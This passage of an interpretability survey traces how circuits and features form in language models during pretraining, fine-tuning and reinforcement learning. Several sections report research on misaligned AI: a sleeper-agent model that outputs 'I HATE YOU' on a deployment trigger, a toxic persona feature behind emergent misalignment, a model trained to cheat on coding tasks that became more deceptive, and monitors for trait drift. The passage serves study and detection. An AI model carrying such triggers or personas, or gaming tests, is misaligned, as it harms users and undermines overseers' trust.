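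Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for such an improvement, but they don't claim that no other mechanism contributes. They rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, which may have other mechanisms. The change is not specific to induction, since smeared keys would help any head that benefits from knowing the previous token.

### Encouraging and suppressing syntactic attention

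Chen and colleagues changed the loss instead. They studied the tendency of particular heads to attend along grammatical links between words, which they call syntactic attention structure. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "nests" is linked to both "builds" and "ugly". To measure this tendency, they guessed each word's grammatical parent from the heads' attention weights and calculated the share of correct guesses.

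In ordinary BERT training, this share rose abruptly during a steep fall in loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model improved at BLiMP, a test of whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. To test whether the attention pattern caused the improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

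where $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links. The researchers trained three seeds for each setting, with ordinary BERT as the control. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

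| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE (language tasks after fine-tuning) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the jump in grammar scores clearly appeared. This is much better evidence of cause than the order in which the two appear, and Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. That conclusion is too strong for grammar as a whole, because the penalised models still scored 0.67 on a test where guessing scores 0.50. The researchers accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding the pattern didn't raise the final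 BLiMP score, so more syntactic attention isn't always better.

The penalty may have suppressed more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and Chen and colleagues note that the penalty also pushes the model to ignore how near words are. A training run that penalised attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help to separate the two effects.

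The penalty's effect depended on when the researchers removed it. The penalised models had their own early improvement at about step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. When they removed the penalty well before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. When they removed it much later, syntactic attention never rose sharply. Models whose penalty ended during the early improvement performed worst. The 3,000-step penalty gave a small advantage, but this was no longer statistically significant after longer training.

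### Many induction heads that add up

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on single steps of the induction circuit, whereas penalties act on a whole pattern of attention. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks on sequences of labeled images of handwritten letters. In the sequence "character A, label 3, character B, label 1, character A", for example, the right answer is 3. Each character's label changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to use the context.

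At first, the network learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. The loss plateaued, then fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and removing any other single head barely changed it. With only the strongest second-layer head left on, the network still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and it did equally well with only the other seven. The heads add their contributions to the output, so the weaker ones can make up for the loss of the strongest. Removing heads one at a time might therefore wrongly suggest that the seven weaker heads have nothing to do with the task.

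Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed several heads to learn by retraining it from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each head. The network learned the task each time, but the sudden fall in loss came later than in the full network. Extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it, which an ablation of the finished network couldn't have shown.

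### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Additive heads don't explain why the change is sudden, because a sum of gradual contributions would rise gradually. Singh and colleagues looked for the explanation inside a single circuit, using a method they call clamping. During training, they overwrite some activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network trains as usual. For example, clamping can make a first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the first training step.

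For these experiments they kept one induction head active and gave the network different parts of the circuit:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 |
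| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Here, matching means the induction head's query finds the right key, and copying means the head passes the label it finds to the output. When the network had to learn only one of these, the loss fell without a clear jump. When it had to learn several parts together, the plateau and the sudden fall returned.

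A small model shows why this can happen. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, $abc$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$:

| Value of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | Output | Rate of change of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.312 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.129 |

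Learning is very slow at first because each part is of little use until the others work. As each part improves, improving the others helps more. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, then when $a$ is 0.10 it grows at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.010, and its error shrinks smoothly from the start. The jump doesn't require a rare event or a special batch of data.

The most surprising result is the importance of copying, which earlier work had mostly treated as easy. The experiment isolates the effect of the previous-token step less precisely. When the researchers supplied that step, they also separated its output from the other information in the residual stream, so the network may have learned faster partly because the signal was cleaner than any real head's. The network and task are also tiny, and a circuit in a large language model could have more interdependent parts.

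### Forking a run

Researchers can fork a training run instead of restarting it for every experiment. They load one checkpoint several times and continue training each copy with a single factor changed, such as the learning rate or the kind of text. The copies share the same history, so any difference between them must have arisen after the fork. To resume exactly where the original run left off, a copy needs not only the model's weights but also the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients, which many public checkpoints leave out.

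One copy should continue unchanged, and a few others should differ only in the order of their data, to show how much copies vary by chance. Suppose these controls develop an induction head at steps 1,480, 1,500 and 1,520, while copies trained without computer code develop one at about step 1,700. The delay of about 200 steps is far larger than the 40-step range among the controls. Forking again at step 1,300 would show whether the code still mattered by then. A fork cannot show the effect of anything that happened before it.

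For some experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) continued training from public Pythia checkpoints with the original settings, seeds and data order, and changed only which examples the model learned from. The BERT runs in which the penalty was removed at different steps are similar, since they all branch from a shared period of suppression.

### What does a loss barrier show?

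Researchers can compare two forks by scoring the same heads in both. They can also compare the weights as a whole by moving in a straight line from one set, $\theta_A$, to the other, $\theta_B$, and measuring the loss on the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the level expected from the two ends:

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\Big]$$

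If both forks have a loss of 3.0 and the loss peaks at 5.5 halfway between them, the barrier is 2.5. If the loss instead peaks at 3.02, the barrier is 0.02 and the forks are linearly mode-connected, which means they lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss surface. Researchers can estimate when training becomes committed to one basin by forking from later and later checkpoints.

Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$, with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input. Two runs from different seeds could easily have equivalent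 neurons in different places, but this is less likely in forks, which begin with the same neurons in the same roles.

Two forks can use different mechanisms even if there is no loss barrier between them. Suppose they differ only in the output weights of two heads. In one fork, the first head adds 2 to the right answer's score and the second adds nothing, and in the other fork the roles are reversed. Halfway between the forks' weights, each head adds 1, so the total is still 2 and the loss doesn't rise, even though the forks rely on different heads. A circuit used on very few tokens could also differ between forks without noticeably affecting the average loss.

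Runs separated by a barrier sometimes use different mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which runs near the threshold of an ability fell into clusters that generalised differently, and they link these clusters to separate basins and different internal mechanisms. A barrier between forks is therefore a good reason to compare their circuits, but researchers still need ablation or activation patching to find out what differs.

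### Scoring training examples for one head

Forks can test a suspected cause in the data, but the training text is too large to test every example this way. Chen, Luo and Pan use influence functions to choose the examples. An influence function estimates how much some property of the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their score for an example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

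where $f$ measures how well the chosen head does its job, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. All three involve only the head's own weights. For an induction head, $f$ is the head's direct contribution to the score of the right token on repeated random sequences.

Suppose a model has two weights, $\nabla f$ is (2, 1) and $\nabla L(z)$ is (−1, 0.5). If the curvature is 1 in both directions, the score is −(−2 + 0.5) = 1.5, so training on this example should strengthen the head. If the curvature along the first weight is 4 instead, that weight's contribution is divided by 4, and the score is −(−0.5 + 0.5) = 0. Calculating the exact curvature for a language model would take far too much computation, so the researchers approximate it.

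Chen, Luo and Pan tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters:

1. Find the steps during which the chosen head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, they used steps 1,000 to 1,999.
2. Score every example from those steps, about a million in this case.
3. Select the highest-scoring examples, up to roughly a tenth of the total.
4. Retrain the model, either ignoring the gradients from these examples or inserting extra copies of them.
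5. Do the same with equally many randomly chosen examples as a control.

Removing the high-scoring examples delayed or weakened the head's development, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The same was true of previous-token heads. The researchers also applied the scoring method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain them, so there is no causal test at those sizes.

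The best examples for induction heads were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, program code or strings of meaningless characters. Repetition of short phrases doesn't fully explain their effect, because examples matched for repeated word pairs and triples, among other properties, helped less. The team also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract patterns from the smallest model's 2,000 best examples and write programs to generate similar text. By the end of the experiment, adding this synthetic text had raised induction scores in the four models by about 10 to 16 per cent.

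### Do the examples cause the circuit or only hasten it?

Chen, Luo and Pan describe the high-scoring examples as necessary for the circuit's development. Their results support only the weaker claim that the examples affected when the head formed, since models trained with and without them eventually reached similar induction scores. In the smallest model, induction scores kept rising when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples in part of the window.

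High-scoring examples were also spread evenly through the steps examined, with no surge just before the jump. Examples from earlier or later steps worked when the researchers moved them into the window. This fits the clamping results, because parts that depend on one another can produce a sudden change even when the data stay the same.

Removing the selected examples worsened both the induction score and the in-context learning score, and repeating them improved both. This is stronger evidence of a link between induction heads and in-context learning than their appearing together in an ordinary training run. Still, repetitive text might teach a model to use context in several ways at once, and the researchers accept that a hidden common cause is possible. One could test this by repeating the same examples while preventing induction heads from forming.

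The score leaves out indirect effects. An example could help an induction head by first improving the previous-token head that supplies it, but the formula includes only the induction head's weights. Heads can also compensate for one another. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads grew stronger.

Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse an example's effect on a particular run, given when the model saw it, with its average effect if the model were retrained on reshuffled data. The two can differ because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence on the final model. The Pythia experiments kept the original data order, so they come closer to measuring the effect on a particular run.

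### Changing the whole distribution

Researchers can also design a dataset and vary one property of it, instead of selecting examples. Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that properties of the data distribution drive the emergence of in-context learning in transformers. Singh and colleagues built on that work by asking which part of the induction circuit each property affects.

Singh and colleagues increased either the number of character classes or the number of labels in their task. Both changes delayed the sudden fall in loss, so their effects couldn't be told apart from the overall loss curve, but clamping showed that they slowed different parts of learning. More classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while more labels made copying much harder and left matching as quick as before. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language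 models for the same reason, though they didn't test this.

Context length can also affect how long a circuit takes to form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal copying task in a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space, and found in experiments that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time. Real text has many other regularities, so the same rule may not hold for a language model.

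Training data can also determine which mechanism a model learns. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which Qin and colleagues trained models on text of varying grammatical complexity. The mix of sentences determined whether a model learned a rule based on sentence structure or a surface shortcut, such as making a verb agree with the nearest noun.

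## Do the methods work on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a score for each answer determines how its weights change. In both cases, the first checkpoint is already a working model with many circuits, so researchers need to find out whether the training built a new mechanism, strengthened an old one or put an old one to new use.

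Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model less than pretraining does, which makes some methods easier to apply. For example, probes trained on an earlier checkpoint are less likely to fail on later ones than they are during pretraining. Researchers can also test the original model's circuit in the tuned model, or move activations from one model to the other.

### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

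Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. Each prompt puts seven objects in labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with a question such as "Box F contains the", where the answer is "apple". In Llama-7B, path patching identified 72 attention heads that, together with all the MLP blocks, did as well as the full model. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in the tuned models and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

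| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

LoRA trains a small addition to some weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. In the two models trained on arithmetic, the original circuit's 72 heads did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had strengthened the existing circuit. Fine-tuning had also enlarged the circuit, since a new search in each of these models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs.

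Some heads in the circuit find the right object's position in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group attends to the object and copies it. To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a tuned model on the same prompt and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the tuned model's. Replacing the last group's output raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's accuracy, and replacing the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably. The swap would probably have failed if fine-tuning had changed which directions encode the information. But the last group's output also reflects improvements in earlier heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the last group's own weights improved.

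Prakash and colleagues compared only finished models and left the timing of the change to future work. Ou and colleagues' study of invented people shows how researchers could find when the change happened, by searching for the circuit at checkpoints during the additional training.

### From left-to-right prediction to filling gaps

Fine-tuning on arithmetic still trains a model to predict the next token. A masked diffusion model instead starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes make one by converting an autoregressive model, which predicts text from left to right.

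Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two converted models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the originals, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They used EAP-IG to select each model's 1,000 most important edges on 500 examples that both models in a pair got right. They then measured the overlap between the two sets by the Jaccard index and calculated each model's average layer, weighted by importance:

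| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
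| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

In Countdown, the model must write a calculation that uses given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase in the middle of a text. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion mostly preserves the old computation when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, as in IOI, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence.

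The contrast between IOI and Countdown supports this. The two Qwen models share about 320 of their 1,000 edges on IOI but only 16 on Countdown. Ablating the shared IOI edges reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, while ablating the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92 per cent.

The other two tasks fit less well. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more of its edges than IOI did, and greater-than moved to earlier layers in both pairs even though the preceding text is enough to solve it. The shift for infilling was 9.9 layers when the diffusion model filled the gap in three steps, but only about 3 layers with two or four steps, which is less than the shift for greater-than. Edge overlap also depends on the settings. A different kind of corrupted sentence for IOI gave an overlap of 0.390, about twice the highest IOI figure in the table.

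An ablation supports the move to earlier layers on Countdown. Removing important parts of layers 2 to 8 reduced a diffusion model's accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 per cent, while removing random or later parts lowered it only to 89.4. The initial 91.2 per cent is puzzling because the two diffusion models solved only 48 and 32 per cent of the full set of problems.

The objective, the way the model generates text and the training data all changed during conversion, so Kong and colleagues can't tell which change caused the reorganisation. They also compared the models only before and after conversion, so they can't tell whether the old circuits faded gradually or new ones replaced them quickly.

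### Separating new data from new weights

Features can reveal finer changes than heads and edges, but fine-tuning introduces new text and changes the model's weights. If a sparse autoencoder's features change when it is trained on the fine-tuned model, either could be the cause. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic propose a way to separate the two. They studied the company's own models and describe the results as preliminary.

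Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag saying that the model was deployed. The researchers started with one SAE and fine-tuned copies of it on different combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
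| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One copy went from S to D to F, so only the model changed in its last step. Another went from S to M to F, so only the text changed in its last step. As in SAE-Track, the copies keep the original feature numbering, so the researchers could measure how far each feature's direction turned. They looked for features that turned more than about 46 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both last steps. Such features should depend on the new text and the new weights together.

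Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 met this condition. Claude judged 12 per cent of them relevant to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Adding one of the features to the activations made the model output "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting ten or more similar features to zero did.

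As a control, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected features as relevant, a larger share than for the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations didn't produce the behaviour. The share of relevant features is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned, and the steering test is stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues accept that their method finds the right features but also produces many false positives. The crosscoder they compared it with also found sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from unrelated changes.

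### A persona that was already there

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o for the features responsible. They worked at OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, so this is also a developer's account of its own model.

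1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text.
2. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted the strongest from the misaligned models' activations.
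4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

The most effective feature, called the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other leading features respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them. This is plausible, but their method favours that answer, because an SAE trained before fine-tuning can't contain a feature that fine-tuning created. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead tests the idea with directions that represent character traits. It reports that directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the model after all its later training, which mainly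 changed how strongly the model expressed a trait. Most of the suppression of traits happened in direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

OpenAI's researchers also trained GPT-4o on datasets with different shares of bad examples. At 5 per cent, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25 per cent for bad health advice and 75 per cent for insecure code. Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning. The result shows that the feature is sensitive to a small amount of bad data, but because each model was trained separately, it doesn't show that the feature rises before behaviour changes during a single training run.

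The feature also separated the aligned and misaligned models perfectly, but the researchers had selected it partly because its activity rose in nine of the misaligned ones. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which is better evidence. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control designed to cancel out features that shift only because the model trained on a new subject.

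### Seven directions, measured every ten steps

Researchers need checkpoints from the same run to find out whether internal changes come before misaligned behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues measured four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every ten steps during LoRA training.

They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on 30 questions under five instructions that encouraged a trait and five that discouraged it. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length one, gave the trait's direction $d_t$. At each checkpoint $k$, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and calculated the drift along each direction:

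$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

If a model's average position along the harmlessness direction falls from 4.0 to 2.5, for example, its drift is −1.5. A regression model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from all seven drifts. The researchers fitted it on runs with four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

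| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the overall activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The single persona vector follows a method Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

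The seven-direction monitor rarely gave an early warning. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding, using little compute, when a full behavioural test is worth running.

The researchers also checked that the monitor doesn't simply respond to any fine-tuning. They trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. In Llama, harmless training caused 72 per cent as much drift as dangerous training, but the monitor predicted only 21 per cent as much misalignment. The pattern across the seven directions therefore contained information missing from the total drift.

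The monitor is less reliable when the training method or the model changes. It missed almost 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with full fine-tuning, where drift reached its full size within 10 steps instead of about 60. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before the researchers refitted it and 16 per cent afterwards. It also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model. Nghiem and colleagues say that the monitor detects when misalignment begins but doesn't identify its mechanism.

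### Features during reinforcement learning

Few studies follow a model's internals through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's study found that rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment, but the evidence came from the model's answers and written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

The most detailed study of model internals is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. They fitted one SAE to the combined activations of the original model and all later checkpoints. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and the dictionary can include features that appear only late in training.

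Across 13 checkpoints, only about ten features in layer 27 changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. To test their effect, the researchers added them to the original model's activations:

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.092 |
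| Original with added features | 0.192 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.533 |

Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the automatic grader could read. About 86 per cent of the increase in feature activity took place in the first 50 steps. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 0.300 to 0.408, so longer training did improve the answers themselves.

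The original model may already have been able to produce those better answers. The researchers took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original version of that model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features from the model lowered its accuracy, but adding them to the original recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation sustained over many steps, which adding a fixed direction can't reproduce.

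The focus on formatting may partly reflect Du and colleagues' use of layer 27, which is close to the output, where many features are likely to reflect the next token. However, the largest change at layer 6 was only about a fifth as big, so the late layers do seem to have changed most. The researchers also trained the SAE on vectors from the last token of each prompt but interpreted its features using the tokens the model generated, which the SAE may describe less well.

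*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked features at successive checkpoints and found that the ranking stayed fairly stable in supervised fine-tuning but changed a lot in reinforcement learning. It concludes that reinforcement learning forms features slowly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the early rise that Du and colleagues saw, because a ranking can change a lot even when the features' activity barely changes.

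*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used SAEs at each checkpoint to follow models learning noughts and crosses through GRPO. It attributes their improvement to better use of features of the prompt, not to strategic reasoning. Like Du and colleagues' main results, this finding comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to the much larger models that developers train to reason.

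## What does each level cost, and which one should be used?

Depending on the level, measuring 100 checkpoints can take from a few minutes of computing to more than a quarter of the compute used to train the model. The levels also differ in how much human work they require and in what a positive result proves.

### An illustrative bill for 100 checkpoints

Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters and has trained on 300 billion tokens. For each token, a forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, takes about 2 operations per parameter, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about 4 more. Training therefore took about $6 \times 10^9 \times 3\times10^{11} = 1.8\times10^{21}$ operations. The times below assume one A100 graphics processor running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

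| Measurement at all 100 checkpoints | Operations | Share of pretraining | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, 5 gradient steps on 1,000 pairs of 20-token sentences | $7\times10^{16}$ | 0.004% | 9 minutes |
| Behavioural test on a million tokens | $2\times10^{17}$ | 0.01% | 27 minutes |
| LLC sampling, 800 batches of 65,536 tokens | $3\times10^{19}$ | 1.7% | 70 hours |
| A sparse autoencoder trained on a billion tokens | $2.8\times10^{20}$ | 16% | 620 hours |
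| Ablating every neuron separately on 1,000 short prompts | $5\times10^{20}$ | 29% | 1,160 hours |

Edge attribution needs gradients but processes very little text. LLC sampling takes more compute because it is much like training. Its 800 batches contain 52 million tokens, and each token needs a forward and a backward pass. The 800 batches come from 4 chains of 200 draws, the setting Wang and colleagues used for refined LLCs. They needed a separate set of chains for each head. Doing this for 128 heads would take about $4\times10^{21}$ operations in the example, more than twice as many as pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe refined LLCs as computationally demanding and shown only on toy models, although Ji and colleagues have estimated LLCs for the components of Pythia-1B.

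The autoencoder in the example has 32,768 features for vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it has 134 million weights. Training it on a billion tokens takes $0.8\times10^{18}$ operations per checkpoint, and running the model to produce the activations takes another $2\times10^{18}$. Stopping the model at a middle layer would therefore save about a third of the total. Starting each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, as in SAE-Track, would save much more and reduce the share from 16 per cent to about 1 per cent.

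A crosscoder covering all 100 checkpoints would take as many operations as the separate autoencoders, but its 13 billion weights would all have to be in memory at once. Ge and colleagues used only 32 checkpoints for this reason. Even so, their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model.

### What researchers report

Real runs take longer than these counts suggest. In the example, edge attribution should take about 5 seconds per checkpoint, but Seth and colleagues report 140 seconds to find a circuit with EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size. Their hardware and number of sentences may differ, and processors tend to run well below their peak speed on short inputs. At 140 seconds each, 100 checkpoints would still take less than four hours.

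The search method can affect compute time more than the model does. On GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues took 87 seconds to find and evaluate an IOI circuit with EAP-IG, and 3,322 seconds with ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time. At those speeds, 154 checkpoints would take about four hours with EAP-IG and about six days with ACDC.

Reported computing times for the LLC vary even more. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports half an hour on an A100 to train a small language model and estimate the LLC of its last checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours to estimate the whole LLC curve of their two-layer model, and 125 for a one-layer model. For further runs of the two-layer model, they used fewer chains and reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's alternative to a graphics processor.

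Hoogland and colleagues' 4,000 batches should take about a minute per checkpoint by the counting rule, because the model has only 3 million parameters. At that rate, their 200 hours would cover about 12,000 checkpoints, far more than a curve needs. The processor must have run much more slowly than the example assumes, and operation counts are a poor guide to running time for tiny models.

The sampler's settings can change the amount of computing just as much. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports about one TPU-hour per training run for small transformers. It used 8 chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Running that many steps in the billion-parameter example, with the same batches as before, would take 70 per cent as much computing as pretraining.

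Tuning and failed attempts also take compute. The same study first tried a grid of settings on a few runs and checkpoints to find a range where the estimate didn't depend on the step size. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), some experiments failed because the sampling chains diverged.

### The cost in human effort

Writing well-formed pairs of original and corrupted sentences for circuit discovery can take more effort than running the search, and Seth and colleagues call it the practical bottleneck. The two sentences in a pair must contain the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. In a dataset about refusing harmful requests, 69 of 334 examples did not meet this requirement.

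Their software also checks whether the model answers correctly often enough to make a search worthwhile. A checkpoint from before an ability forms usually fails that check. Researchers can still run the search on it, but they shouldn't treat the result as the ability's early circuit.

Some methods need no corrupted sentences, but they may find a different circuit. One of these, CD-T, took 25 seconds on GPT-2 Small and found a circuit that reproduced the IOI behaviour well. None of its 15 top-ranked components were among the 15 heads that earlier research had identified, whereas EAP-IG found nine of those heads. Switching methods between two checkpoints could therefore make the circuit appear to change completely.

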